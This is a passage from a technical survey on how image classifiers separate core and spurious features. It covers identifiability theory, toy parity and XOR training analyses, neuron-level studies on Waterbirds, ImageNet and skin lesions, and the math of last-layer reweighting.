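An intervention changes how a particular feature arises, which gives more information than an arbitrary change of environment. A hard intervention on the background, such as pasting birds onto random scenery, makes the background independent of bird type. A soft intervention only alters the dependence, for example by lowering the agreement between background and bird type from 95% to 80%. In *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) review what each kind guarantees. They credit Varici and colleagues (2025) with showing that one hard intervention per feature is enough to identify the features and their causal relations. With one soft intervention per feature, each feature may remain mixed with its direct and indirect causes.

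Chen, Liu and Wang prove a result for environments that differ without interventions on single features. Each feature is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise, and one fixed matrix mixes the features into the observations. The noise terms must be independent, with at most one Gaussian, and the causal weights must vary enough between environments. With at least as many environments as features, the data then determine the causal graph and almost determine the features. A feature can remain mixed with one of its direct causes if that cause also directly influences everything the feature influences.

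This exception matters for spurious correlations because it means the theorem isolates the core feature only when that feature is the cause of the spurious one. Suppose bird type, the core feature c, influences the background s, so that s = kc + noise, where k varies between environments. The quantity s + 2c obeys an equation of the same form, with k + 2 in place of k, so it fits the data as well as s does. The background therefore remains mixed with bird type, but c is recovered up to its scale. If the influence runs the other way, because photographers choose a location and then photograph whatever birds live there, c remains mixed with the background instead.

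The number of environments required is a further obstacle. The features in this theorem include every independent source of variation in the representation, many of which count as noise here. If representing lighting, pose and similar factors takes 100 features, the theorem requires 100 environments, and the user has to know that number in advance. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data.

Paired images can supply similar information with less effort. If two pictures differ only in their background, the linear formula gives h₁ − h₂ = V(s₁ − s₂), so the difference between their representations reveals the spurious direction. Such pairs might come from editing a picture or from neighbouring frames of a video. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on pairs that differed in one randomly chosen factor, without labels for which factor had changed. The pairs preserved the correlation in the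 data, yet the models separated the factors much better than models trained on single images, and often perfectly. Using pairs this way requires someone to guarantee that everything else stayed the same, which is information the network does not have on its own.

### Learning from several tasks

Training one network on several tasks is another way to narrow down the possible splits. Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, consider a network with a shared representation of d numbers and a separate linear output layer for each task. Suppose two such networks, with representations h and h′, make identical predictions on d tasks. Stacking their output weights into matrices W and W′ gives

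Wh = W′h′, and so h = W⁻¹W′h′

The two representations are therefore the same up to a linear map if the d tasks differ enough for W to be invertible. Waterbirds has only one task, so its output layer constrains only one direction.

A linear map can still mix core and spurious features. To rule out this mixing, Chen, Horwood and colleagues assume that each task divides the same underlying factors into core and spurious ones in its own way. The target is a weighted sum of the task's core factors, while its spurious factors depend on the target with a strength that differs between tasks. Under their conditions, the differences between tasks identify each factor up to scale and order. Their method therefore benefits when a factor is core for one task and spurious for another, but this variation makes it hard to label the parts of a representation in a way that holds for all tasks.

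### Core for one label, spurious for another

If the task in Waterbirds were to name the background, the bird would be the spurious feature, but a frozen network's activations would not change. "Core" and "spurious" describe how a feature relates to a label, so even a perfect separation into directions or neurons cannot show which part to keep.

Networks trained on ImageNet provide real examples because they use one representation for all 1,000 classes. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) define a core feature of a class as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, since the neurons of such networks often respond to recognisable visual patterns. For each of 232 classes, they chose the five neurons with the largest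 average contribution to the class score. Five crowd workers looked at the images and regions that most activated each neuron and judged whether it responded to the object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs were spurious.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extended the survey to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of 5,000 class-neuron pairs were spurious. For 15 classes, all five neurons were spurious. One neuron, which probably responds to mountains, was spurious for Alpine ibex, marmot and ski but core for mountain, valley and volcano. Deleting that neuron might make the network rely less on scenery to identify an ibex, but it would also remove evidence the network needs to recognise a volcano. Changing the output weights separately for each class avoids this conflict.

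Spurious features also differ in how useful they are. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi give the example of a matchstick whose flame is so bright that it hides the match. The flame is not part of the matchstick, but it is good evidence that one is present. For the class "drake", by contrast, Singla and Feizi found that a standard ResNet-50 depended heavily on spurious features. Adding noise to any spurious region lowered its accuracy by more than 40%, while adding noise to any core region lowered it by less than 5%. This result does not itself show that the reliance is harmful, but such a network would probably do badly on drakes in unfamiliar surroundings.

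The flame also shows that two common definitions of "core" can classify the same feature differently. If core features must be part of the object, the flame is spurious. But if flames accompany matchsticks equally often in every environment, IRM gives no grounds for rejecting the flame. Which definition is appropriate depends on the classifier's purpose, particularly whether it will have to recognise unlit matches.

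### What a task and some labels can settle

The impossibility results concern unlabelled data, but in practice someone repairing a classifier has a task and usually some labels. The task determines what counts as core. It also makes the problem smaller, because the repair requires only one reliable core part, not a separate coordinate for every factor in the image.

Träuble and colleagues found that a few labels can be enough to separate factors that a network has mixed. In the autoencoders trained on the strongly correlated Shapes3D images, they identified the two coordinates that mixed size and angle, then fitted a linear regression to predict the true size and angle from them. The average entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and to 0.15 with 10,000. The correction worked less well for factors without a natural order, such as colour, and when more than two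 coordinates were mixed. The three-part autoencoder described earlier also relied on labels for both bird and background.

Class labels alone provide less information about which feature is core. If every label is correct and some birds appear on backgrounds typical of another class, the bird is the only feature that fits every example. If the background matches the label in every example, bird and background fit equally well. Label errors can even make the background the better predictor. If the bird type agrees with the recorded label in 90% of examples and the background agrees in 95%, nothing in the training set shows that the background is the wrong feature. A user then needs labels for the background, balanced data or one of the other sources of information above.

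People can also supply the split by marking regions of an image. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi turned the workers' judgements into approximate outlines of core regions for more than a million images. They then trained a ResNet-50, adding noise outside these regions on some batches and penalising the model's sensitivity to anything outside them. On test images with noise outside the core regions, this model's accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 52.0% after standard training. On ordinary images, accuracy was about the same, at 75.0% for this model and 74.4% after standard training.

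Such labels cover only what people thought to check or could see. The ImageNet workers judged five of the network's 2,048 neurons for each class, and Singla and Feizi caution that their method may miss attributes without a clear location in the image, such as gender.

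## Do results from toy models hold in real networks?

The clearest support for the idea that networks keep core and spurious features in separate neurons, the strictest form of separation, comes from small artificial problems. In these problems, researchers know which inputs carry which feature and can follow every weight during training. They can do neither with photographs, so it is an open question how much of the toy evidence applies to networks trained on them.

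### Features built from plus and minus ones

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) builds inputs from coordinates that are each +1 or −1. One rule computes the core feature, which is the label, from some of the coordinates. Another computes the spurious feature from a separate set, and the remaining coordinates are irrelevant. Let α be the share of training examples in which the two features agree.

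In one version, both features are parities, or products of their coordinates. With ten core coordinates, reversing the sign of any one reverses the label, and no coordinate predicts the label on its own, so a network has to learn all ten together. The other version uses staircase functions, which depend on the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, so a network can learn the first term and build on it. Learning time grows exponentially with the number of coordinates for a parity, but only polynomially for a staircase. Experimenters can therefore set how hard each feature is to learn, which they can't do with Waterbirds.

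Qiu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on fresh examples at every step. At 90% agreement, its neurons divided into a core group and a spurious group. Almost all the spurious neurons kept their largest weights on the spurious coordinates throughout training. The core neurons came from those that had not responded to the spurious coordinates early on, and they built up weight on the core coordinates later. A four-layer network trained on staircases showed the same division, with the core neurons in one layer drawing mainly on the core neurons in the layer below.

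### Why the core feature arrives late

If the spurious feature is simpler than the core feature, it has an advantage from the first training step. For parities with s spurious and c core coordinates out of n, the initial gradient on the spurious coordinates exceeds that on the core ones by a factor that grows like (2α − 1)n^((c−s)/2). With four spurious and ten core coordinates, this factor grows with the cube of n.

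Once the network has learned the spurious feature, the core feature also receives a weaker signal. The best prediction from the spurious feature alone gives probability α to the class it indicates. The remaining error is then 1 − α on an example that follows the correlation and α on an exception. The gradient towards the core feature is proportional to this error, which averages

α(1 − α) + (1 − α)α = 2α(1 − α)

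Without a correlation, the average is ½, so the correlation multiplies the core gradient by 4α(1 − α). This factor is 0.36 at 90% agreement and 0.04 at 99%.

In the experiments, the time needed to learn the core feature changed little until agreement reached about 80%, then rose steeply. Even at 99% agreement, a network with an unlimited supply of examples eventually learned the core rule perfectly. With a fixed dataset, slower learning led to lower final accuracy. Spurious features almost as complex as the core feature also delayed learning, though by less.

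### Spurious features remain after the core feature is learned

When agreement was high, the spurious feature stayed decodable and its neurons kept their weights long after the network had learned the core feature, even with regularisation. At about 60% agreement, the spurious feature gradually faded.

Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simplified network made of a core part and a spurious part. The core part adds γ_c to the score of the correct class. The spurious part adds γ_s on examples that follow the correlation and subtracts it on exceptions. With φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the average loss is proportional to

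−α log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − α) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

They state that the best γ_s approaches zero as γ_c grows without limit, but under their formula it approaches ½ log(α/(1 − α)). For large γ_c, the loss is close to e^(−γ_c) multiplied by αe^(−γ_s) + (1 − α)e^(γ_s), which is smallest at that value. At 90% agreement, the best γ_s therefore falls from 2.2, before the network has learned anything about the core feature, towards a limit of 1.1. This correction strengthens their conclusion, because it means that on imbalanced data some reliance on the spurious feature always lowers the loss, however well the network has learned the core feature.

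On balanced data, α is ½ and the best γ_s is zero, so last-layer retraining in the toy network works by shrinking the output weights of the spurious neurons. The next table gives the average size of these weights.

| Output layer | Parity, core neurons | Parity, spurious neurons | Staircase, core neurons | Staircase, spurious neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
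| Retrained on the original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

For parities, the ratio of core to spurious weight rose from 1.6 to 57 after retraining on balanced data. The spurious weight after this retraining was rounded to 0.01, so the true ratio could be from about 40 to over 100. Retraining on the original data also raised the ratio, to 3.6, but left far more weight on the spurious neurons than retraining on balanced data did.

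### XOR with a one-coordinate shortcut

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a simpler problem, for which they could prove how training proceeds. Each input has d coordinates of +1 or −1. The label, −x₁x₂, is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, so it is +1 when they differ. The third coordinate is the spurious feature, and the remaining coordinates are noise. One neuron can detect the spurious feature, while the smallest ideal network for the XOR has four neurons.

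Training has an initial stage with two parts, followed by a much longer stage. In the first part, each neuron's weight on the spurious coordinate takes the same sign as its output weight, so neurons favouring the class +1 respond to a spurious value of +1. In the second part, the spurious weights grow geometrically. The core weights can grow at a similar rate, but they start far behind because the boost they receive at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d. The network's predictions soon match the spurious coordinate on almost every input.

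In the long second stage, the network classifies most training examples correctly and with growing confidence. The gradients from these examples shrink. This slows the growth of the spurious weights, but it slows the core weights much more, because their growth rate falls exponentially as confidence rises.

The main theorem covers extreme correlation, where the share of exceptions falls faster than 1/log d as the number of coordinates d grows. After a number of steps proportional to log(d)/η, where η is the learning rate, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that follow the correlation and to zero on exceptions, which is worse than guessing. Without the spurious feature, about the same number of steps is enough to learn the XOR. The theorem does not cover much longer training or a fixed share of exceptions, such as the 5% in Waterbirds.

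With a fixed share, the spurious weights eventually overshoot. Each step changes a spurious weight in proportion to α − φ(γ), where γ measures the network's average confidence from the spurious feature. Once φ(γ) exceeds α, the weight shrinks and the core feature can grow.

LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this case with 100 coordinates and ten neurons. When exceptions were common enough, several neurons learned the core feature after about 500 steps. Neurons with large core weights had small spurious weights, and vice versa. The group with large core weights was larger when exceptions were more common, but the spurious feature never disappeared completely. Qiu and colleagues observed the same division, also in simulation. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not prove that it occurs, and they expect a proof to require new techniques.

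### How long the core feature takes to overtake

They do analyse an idealised version with a single representative neuron. Its spurious weight settles at √γ*, where γ* = log(α/(1 − α)). From a small initial value w₀, its core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2α(1 − α)γ*

and overtakes the spurious weight at the time

τ* = log(√γ*/w₀)/R

The factor 2α(1 − α) is the average remaining error from the Boolean model, so the core feature is learned slowly for the same reason in both analyses. The factor γ* appears because the idealisation sets the neuron's output weight equal to its spurious weight.

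Suppose w₀ = 0.01 and exceptions make up 10% of the data. Then γ* = log 9 ≈ 2.20, and the spurious weight settles at 1.48. The core weight has to grow by a factor of 148 to match it, and the logarithm of 148 is 5.00. Its exponential growth rate is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.20 ≈ 0.396, so the crossing takes about 12.6 time units, or about 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.05.

| Share of exceptions | γ* | Growth rate R | Crossing time |
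|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.396 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59.0 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 |

The starting value w₀ also matters more when exceptions are rare. Reducing it to 0.001 adds about 6 time units when 10% of examples are exceptions and about 25 when 1% are. This is a simple explanation of how a core feature can be missing after a normal amount of training even though the data contain enough information to learn it.

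However, the formula describes when the core feature overtakes the spurious one, not whether the two separate. Its single neuron carries both features, in equal amounts when the overtaking happens. The separate groups of neurons appear only in the simulations.

### Inputs that are already separate

The main objection to these models is that they assume the separation they are supposed to explain. Qiu and colleagues concede that their dataset assumes "completely separate" core and spurious features, which real data may not have. Their example is text datasets such as MultiNLI, where removing a negation word can change what a sentence means. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, the 2026 paper mentioned at the start, likewise uses a data model chosen because it separates the features cleanly.

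LaBonte and Muthukumar partly answer this objection by pointing out that rotating the inputs doesn't affect their analysis. The features therefore only need to occupy perpendicular directions, not separate input coordinates. This is still a strong condition, because no fixed rotation of an image's pixels puts the bird in one set of coordinates and the background in another. The bird can appear anywhere and in any pose, so a real network has to construct the directions that the toy network receives in its inputs.

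Qiu and colleagues also assume part of the result in their theory. To show that core learning is slower and that the spurious feature is retained, they start from a network already divided into a spurious part and a remainder. They acknowledge that proving the two parts stay disjoint would be difficult.

One of their lemmas suggests why toy neurons specialise. If a neuron's spurious weights are large enough, the core coordinates can't change whether the neuron is active. The average gradient for the weight on a core coordinate x_j then depends on the label multiplied by x_j. When the label is a parity of the core coordinates, this equals the product of the other core coordinates, which is +1 and −1 equally often, so the average gradient is zero and the neuron stays purely spurious.

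The cancellation requires at least two core coordinates. If the core feature were a single coordinate, the label multiplied by x_j would always be 1, and the spurious neuron would also learn the core feature. This may help explain why the feature-contamination model, in which each core feature predicts the label on its own, produces mixed neurons. The two toy models differ in other ways too, but they show that specialisation depends on the form of the core feature and is not a general property of ReLU networks. Photographs probably contain both kinds of core feature. A webbed foot is evidence of a waterbird by itself, while some species can be told apart only by a combination of markings.

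In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) assume that all neurons divide into disjoint core and spurious sets, and that connections between the sets have a negligible effect in the long run. They cite Qiu and colleagues, among others, in support. Their theorems therefore describe what would follow if neurons separated this way, but add no evidence that they do.

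### Pretrained networks and harder shortcuts

The order of learning is easier to check in real networks than the arrangement of neurons. On the car-and-truck version of Dominoes, Qiu and colleagues found learning curves like those of the toy models when the network started from random weights. The network learned the spurious digit before the photograph.

In pretrained networks, the core feature was often highly decodable before any training on the correlated data. These networks were also much less sensitive than networks trained from scratch to the strength of the correlation or the difficulty of the spurious feature. The idea that networks learn the spurious feature quickly and the core feature slowly therefore describes training from scratch better than the fine-tuning that most benchmark studies use. On Waterbirds, the two kinds of training can't be compared, because a network that starts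 from random weights fails to learn the core feature.

In the toy models, the network also learns the spurious feature clearly before the core one only when the spurious feature is unusually easy. With two parities of different lengths, it learns the spurious feature almost completely before it makes visible progress on the core one, but with staircases of similar length, it learns both at once. To test this on photographs, Qiu and colleagues made a harder version of Dominoes in which the core task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious pictures show cars and trucks.

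This matters for methods that use early mistakes to find the exceptions. Just Train Twice, for example, stops training early, treats the misclassified examples as the minority group, and gives them more weight in a second round. On the harder Dominoes, the overlap between the examples such methods identified and the true minority group stayed below 0.5 throughout training, where overlap is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. After a second round of training with the best of these guesses, worst-group accuracy was 53%.

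Last-layer retraining also helped less on this dataset. The original network was about 69% accurate on balanced test data. Retraining its last layer on balanced data raised this to about 78%, only about half of the way to the 85% reached by a network trained without the correlation. In this case, the network had learned a worse version of the core feature, as the slower learning in the toy model would suggest.

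### Counting shared neurons in image networks

Individual neurons are harder to classify in image networks because a neuron's weights on the pixels don't show its role. Qiu and colleagues instead refitted the output layer twice, first to predict the core feature and then the spurious one, and counted the neurons with weights above a small threshold in each fit. Few neurons passed the threshold in both fits, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that the last layer represents the two features separately.

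The last column gives the number of neurons the two fits would be expected to share if they had chosen at random and independently from the 2,048 in a ResNet-50. This baseline is the product of the two set sizes divided by 2,048, and it assumes that all three networks were ResNet-50s.

| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Shared neurons | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
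| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

In all three cases, the overlap is slightly higher than random choice would produce. Each fit used a small fraction of the neurons, and two small sets chosen at random rarely share many members. The counts are therefore not evidence that core and spurious features are encoded in separate neurons.

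The overlap can also be small when every neuron mixes the two features. Suppose a network has two copies of the earlier pair of neurons, c + s and c − s. One fit could recover the core feature from the first pair, and the other could recover the spurious feature from the second. The two fits would then share no neurons.

Qiu and colleagues also set the weights of the shared neurons to zero and measured how well the core feature could still be decoded, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On Waterbirds, the score fell from 0.834 to 0.779, equivalent to a drop in accuracy from about 92% to 89%. On CelebA it fell from 0.814 to 0.792, and on Dominoes it hardly changed. Most of the core feature could thus be decoded from the remaining neurons, but this does not show that they carry nothing else.

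The same reasoning applies to Li and colleagues' test on Colored MNIST, where a fit with an ℓ1 penalty kept 4 of 32 neurons. Such a penalty tends to keep only some of the neurons that carry similar information. The result shows that a sparse readout exists. To establish that the neurons form separate groups, one would also have to show that the four neurons don't respond to the other feature and that the discarded neurons don't carry the selected feature.

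### Neurons that respond to patches

A more direct approach is to examine which parts of an image each neuron responds to. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, did this on the skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches that they had used to test last-layer retraining. For each neuron just before the output layer, they computed a heatmap of the image regions that drive it and kept only the strongest regions. The neuron's score is the share of these regions' area that falls on the patch, averaged over 50 training images.

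In a ResNet-18, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons that scored above 0.7 consistently responded to the patch, and those below 0.2 responded mostly to the lesion. Neurons in between responded to one or the other depending on the image. Le and colleagues conclude that some neurons in convolutional networks encode only spurious features and that others encode both core and spurious features. "Only" is too strong here, because even the highest-scoring neuron had on average about a fifth of its strongest region outside the patch.

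They then deleted the neurons that scored above 0.7. If those neurons held the whole spurious component, the remaining network should have recognised malignant lesions equally well with and without a patch.

| Network | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 37% | 20 points |
| Patch neurons deleted | 59% | 40% | 19 points |
| Output layer refitted on balanced data | 75% | 51% | 24 points |
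| Patch neurons deleted, then refitted | 77% | 56% | 21 points |

Deleting these neurons reduced the difference by only one point without a refit and three points with a refit, so most of the patch's influence must pass through other neurons, probably the mixed ones. The strictest grade of separation holds for a few neurons in this network but not for the representation as a whole.

The size of the remaining effect is less certain, because the patches on malignant lesions are again pasted in. In the 2023 experiment, retraining made malignant lesions with a patch easier to recognise than those without one, the opposite of the pattern here.

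### Vision transformers

Le and colleagues found it harder to identify a clear set of neurons that encode only spurious features in vision transformers. This agrees with the earlier finding that DINOv2 has no distinct background neurons. In two-dimensional projections of a ResNet-18's representations, images clustered by class and then, within each class, by spurious attribute. In those of a vision transformer, images with the same spurious attribute tended to mix across classes, although the network classified about 99% of the training images correctly. Such projections can distort distances, so they are only suggestive.

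Less specialised neurons did not always mean worse predictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy for five networks that all began with ImageNet pretraining.

| Network | Type | Waterbirds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 46% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 63% | 22% |
| ResNeXt | Convolutional | 70% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 65% | 16% |
| DeiT | Transformer | 66% | 12% |

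The transformers did worst on skin lesions but slightly better than ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. ResNet-18, in which Le and colleagues identified patch neurons, did worst of all on Waterbirds. The presence of neurons dedicated to one feature is therefore a poor guide to how robust a network's predictions are. None of these toy models has attention layers, so their results are no reason to expect a transformer to have separate neurons for different features.

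### Learning rate and batch size

The way a network is trained can change how specialised its neurons become, even within one architecture. The two ResNet-18s described earlier, trained on Colored MNIST at different learning rates, differed widely in how many of their filters followed the class more closely than the colour. An experiment at a single learning rate is therefore not enough to determine how far convolutional networks separate their components.

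Batch size, the number of examples used for each update, may have a similar effect. Smaller batches make the updates noisier. On Colored MNIST, Li and colleagues found that reducing the batch size made the network rely less on colour, while adding random noise to the images made it rely more on colour.

Their explanation comes from evolutionary game theory. It treats each training example as a player whose strategy is to push the network towards either the core or the spurious feature, and whose payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common. The two stable outcomes are for all examples to push towards the core feature or for all to push towards the spurious one. According to their analysis, updates that use the whole dataset favour the spurious outcome and small batches favour the core one. The analysis assumes separate groups of neurons,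 but the measured effect of batch size does not depend on that assumption.

These effects limit how far the XOR theorem applies. Its proof requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of coordinates grows, and batches considerably larger than the number of coordinates. Both conditions keep the updates close to their average. If noisier updates favour the core feature, the theorem applies where networks are especially likely to rely on the spurious one. Nobody has shown that the result holds with the larger learning rates and smaller batches common in practice.

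### Results by grade of separation

The experiments test different grades of separation, and several use weaker tests than their conclusions require.

| Setting | Grade of separation tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean parities and staircases, small ReLU networks | One component per neuron | Two groups of neurons in simulations, with separate inputs by construction |
| XOR, extreme correlation | None; tests whether the network learns the core feature | Accuracy on exceptions tends to zero (theorem) |
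| XOR, milder correlation | One component per neuron | Two groups among ten neurons (simulation) |
| Harder Dominoes | Decodability of the core feature | Retraining recovers about half of the lost accuracy |
| Waterbirds, Dominoes and CelebA, core and spurious refits | Decodability from largely different neurons | 5 to 12 shared neurons, slightly more than random choice would give |
| Colored MNIST, ℓ1 penalty | Decodability from few neurons | The fit kept 4 of 32 neurons |
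| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | One component per neuron, judged by location | Some patch neurons and many mixed ones; deleting the patch neurons changes little |
| Vision transformers | One component per neuron, judged by location | A clear set of spurious neurons is harder to find |
| Colored MNIST, two learning rates | Which feature each filter follows more closely | Class dominates in 55.4% of filters in one network and 85.9% in the other |

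## When can reweighting separate overlapping components?

In image networks, many neurons respond to both core and spurious features, so a new output layer has to combine neurons to cancel the spurious part. This also amplifies noise, and the amount depends on how much the core and spurious directions overlap.

"Reweighting" can refer to the activations or to the training examples. Last-layer retraining gives the activations new weights in the output layer, and importance weighting gives some examples more weight in the loss. Overlap limits what new activation weights can achieve. Example weights can correct an imbalance in the data, but they often lose their effect in large networks.

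### The cost of cancelling the background

Let h = uc + vs + noise, where the unit vectors u and v are the core and spurious directions and ρ is their overlap. The features c and s have mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated because the data is balanced. The noise has variance σ² in every direction.

To read the bird type exactly and ignore the background, the output weights must satisfy w·u = 1 and w·v = 0. The shortest vector that does so is

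w = (u − ρv)/(1 − ρ²)

The squared length of w is 1/(1 − ρ²). The noise in the score has variance σ²‖w‖², so cancelling the background multiplies the noise variance by 1/(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.56 at an overlap of 0.6, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. If u and v are parallel, no suitable w exists.

For example, suppose the first neuron carries c + 0.6s and the second carries 0.8s, which gives an overlap of 0.6. Subtracting 0.75 times the second neuron from the first cancels s and leaves c, but raises the noise variance from σ² to (1 + 0.75²)σ² = 1.5625σ².

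### Why the best weights keep some of the background

An output layer that minimises the average error doesn't cancel the background completely, even on perfectly balanced data. The mean squared error in predicting c is

(w·u − 1)² + (w·v)² + σ²‖w‖²

The last term favours short weight vectors, so accepting a little of the background can pay for itself by reducing the noise.

The solution is easiest to find from the sum and difference of the features. The sum c + s moves the representation along u + v, and the difference c − s moves it along u − v, which is perpendicular. The signal has variance 1 + ρ in the first of these directions and 1 − ρ in the second. Least squares shrinks its estimate of each quantity by the signal's share of the total variance. With ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 0.1, it keeps 1.9/2.0 = 0.95 of the sum but only 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 of the difference. Since c is half the sum plus half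 the difference, the estimate is

0.475(c + s) + 0.25(c − s) = 0.725c + 0.225s

The next table compares these lowest-error weights with the exact ones. The accuracies hold when c and s are each +1 or −1 and the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.1.

| Overlap | Exact weights, accuracy in every group | Lowest-error weights, response to c and s | Accuracy where bird and background match | Accuracy where they don't |
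|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.91 and 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 99.4% | 0.87 and 0.07 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| 0.9 | 91.6% | 0.73 and 0.23 | 99.3% | 90.3% |
| 0.99 | 67.2% | 0.52 and 0.43 | over 99.9% | 64.0% |

At an overlap of 0.9, the lowest-error weights are more accurate on average than the exact weights (94.8% against 91.6%) but less accurate in the worst group. In this model, no linear weights have a higher worst-group accuracy than the exact ones. Logistic regression makes the same kind of compromise as least squares, so refitting on balanced data does not by itself maximise worst-group accuracy. This may be one reason last-layer retraining left the Core Effect Percentage on Dominoes well below that of a network trained without the correlation.

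How much harm overlap does depends on the noise. If the noise variance were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the responses at an overlap of 0.9 would be 0.99 and 0.005, and the background would hardly matter. To tell whether a linear layer can separate two directions, one therefore needs to know both the angle between them and how much noise lies along the direction that distinguishes them.

### Penalties on the weights

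A penalty λ‖w‖² has the same effect on the squared-error solution as extra noise of variance λ. In the example with an overlap of 0.9, adding a penalty of λ = 0.1 lowers the response to the bird from 0.73 to 0.62 and raises the response to the background from 0.23 to 0.29. The background's influence relative to the bird's rises from 31% to 46%.

Whitening can prevent this increase because the penalty then no longer favors high-variance directions. Here, the representation varies ten times as much along u + v as along u − v, the direction that distinguishes bird from background. After whitening, the penalty shrinks both responses by the same factor, so the relative influence stays at 31%. Whitening cannot remove the part of this influence that comes from the noise itself.

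Rescaling each neuron to unit variance, as Kirichenko and colleagues do before retraining, is not enough because it leaves the neurons correlated. Holstege and colleagues compared rescaling with whitening, which also removes the correlations, on linear classifiers fitted to the correlated Waterbirds data. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing, while rescaling lowered it by 10.1 points. Whitening also improved last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. These results fit the explanation above, though Holstege and colleagues did not measure the overlap in their networks.

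### Dropping or scaling single neurons

A full linear layer can subtract one neuron from another, but a method that only keeps or drops neurons cannot. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron is useful even though it carries only background, because the output layer can use it to cancel the background in the first. If it is deleted, the best remaining classifier responds to bird and background with strengths 0.68 and 0.41, compared with 0.87 and 0.07 for the full layer. At a noise variance of 0.1, its accuracy where bird and background disagree is about 90%, compared with 99% for the full layer.

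This is a risk for *NeuronTune*, which removes neurons with high activations on misclassified examples before fitting a new output layer. But it does not always happen. In the skin-lesion network described earlier, refitting worked slightly better after deleting the patch neurons than before.

Scaling neurons is more flexible than dropping them. With two classes, multiplying each neuron by its own factor before a fixed output layer can produce any set of output weights, if the original weights are not zero and the factors can be negative. With more classes, scaling is less flexible than retraining the whole output layer because every class shares the same factors.

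Last-layer retraining with an ℓ1 penalty falls between retraining the full layer and selecting neurons. Le and colleagues found that it set 65% of the output weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin lesions, and concluded that the corresponding features were irrelevant. But the penalty also discourages using one neuron to cancel the background in another. In the two-neuron example, the exact weights have a total size of 1.75, while using the first neuron alone requires only 1. A neuron can therefore receive a weight of zero even though it would help remove the background.

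### Correlation left in the retraining data

Even without overlap, a remaining correlation between core and spurious features in the retraining data can cause a problem. The correlation coefficient r is 0.9 when the features agree on 95% of examples.

Suppose that a user could measure c and s perfectly and fitted the label to both by least squares. With n examples and label noise of variance ν, the estimated weight on c has variance

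ν/(n(1 − r²))

At r = 0.9, the correlation multiplies this variance by 5.3, the same factor as for an overlap of 0.9. The extra error from correlation is in the estimated weights and shrinks as the user collects more examples, but the extra noise from overlap affects every new image regardless of the training set's size.

The formula also gives the number of exceptions a user needs. If the two features agree in a share p of examples, then r = 2p − 1 and 1 − r² = 4p(1 − p), so n(1 − r²) equals 4p times the number of exceptions. The Waterbirds training set has 240 exceptions at 95% agreement, which makes it equivalent to 4 × 0.95 × 240 = 912 balanced examples by this measure. To match 500 balanced examples, a user needs 132 exceptions at 95% agreement and 126 at 99%. The number needed hardly depends on the correlation, but finding that many exceptions takes about 2,600 examples at 95% agreement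 and 12,600 at 99%.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) derives the same factor for two features with d dimensions each, only one of which determines the label. If the features vary equally in training and testing, the expected error of a least-squares fit exceeds the minimum by νd/n when the fit uses only the core feature, and by 2νd/(n(1 − r²)) when it uses both. At r = 0.9, the second excess is about 10.5 times the first. Even so, the paper proves that using both features minimises the worst-case error when the user doesn't know which one is core, provided that the signal is strong enough for the number of examples.

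At r = 1 there are no exceptions, so the two effects cannot be told apart. Liu and colleagues report that last-layer retraining reached 89.7% worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds but only 48.2% on a version in which bird and background always matched. Standard training reached 46.4% on that version. The retraining data presumably contained no exceptions either. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 89.9% with a network trained without the missing groups by including those groups in the refit. Liu and colleagues reached 79.7% without exceptions by using CLIP to locate the parts of each picture that match the word "bird", but this method uses outside information about which feature is core.

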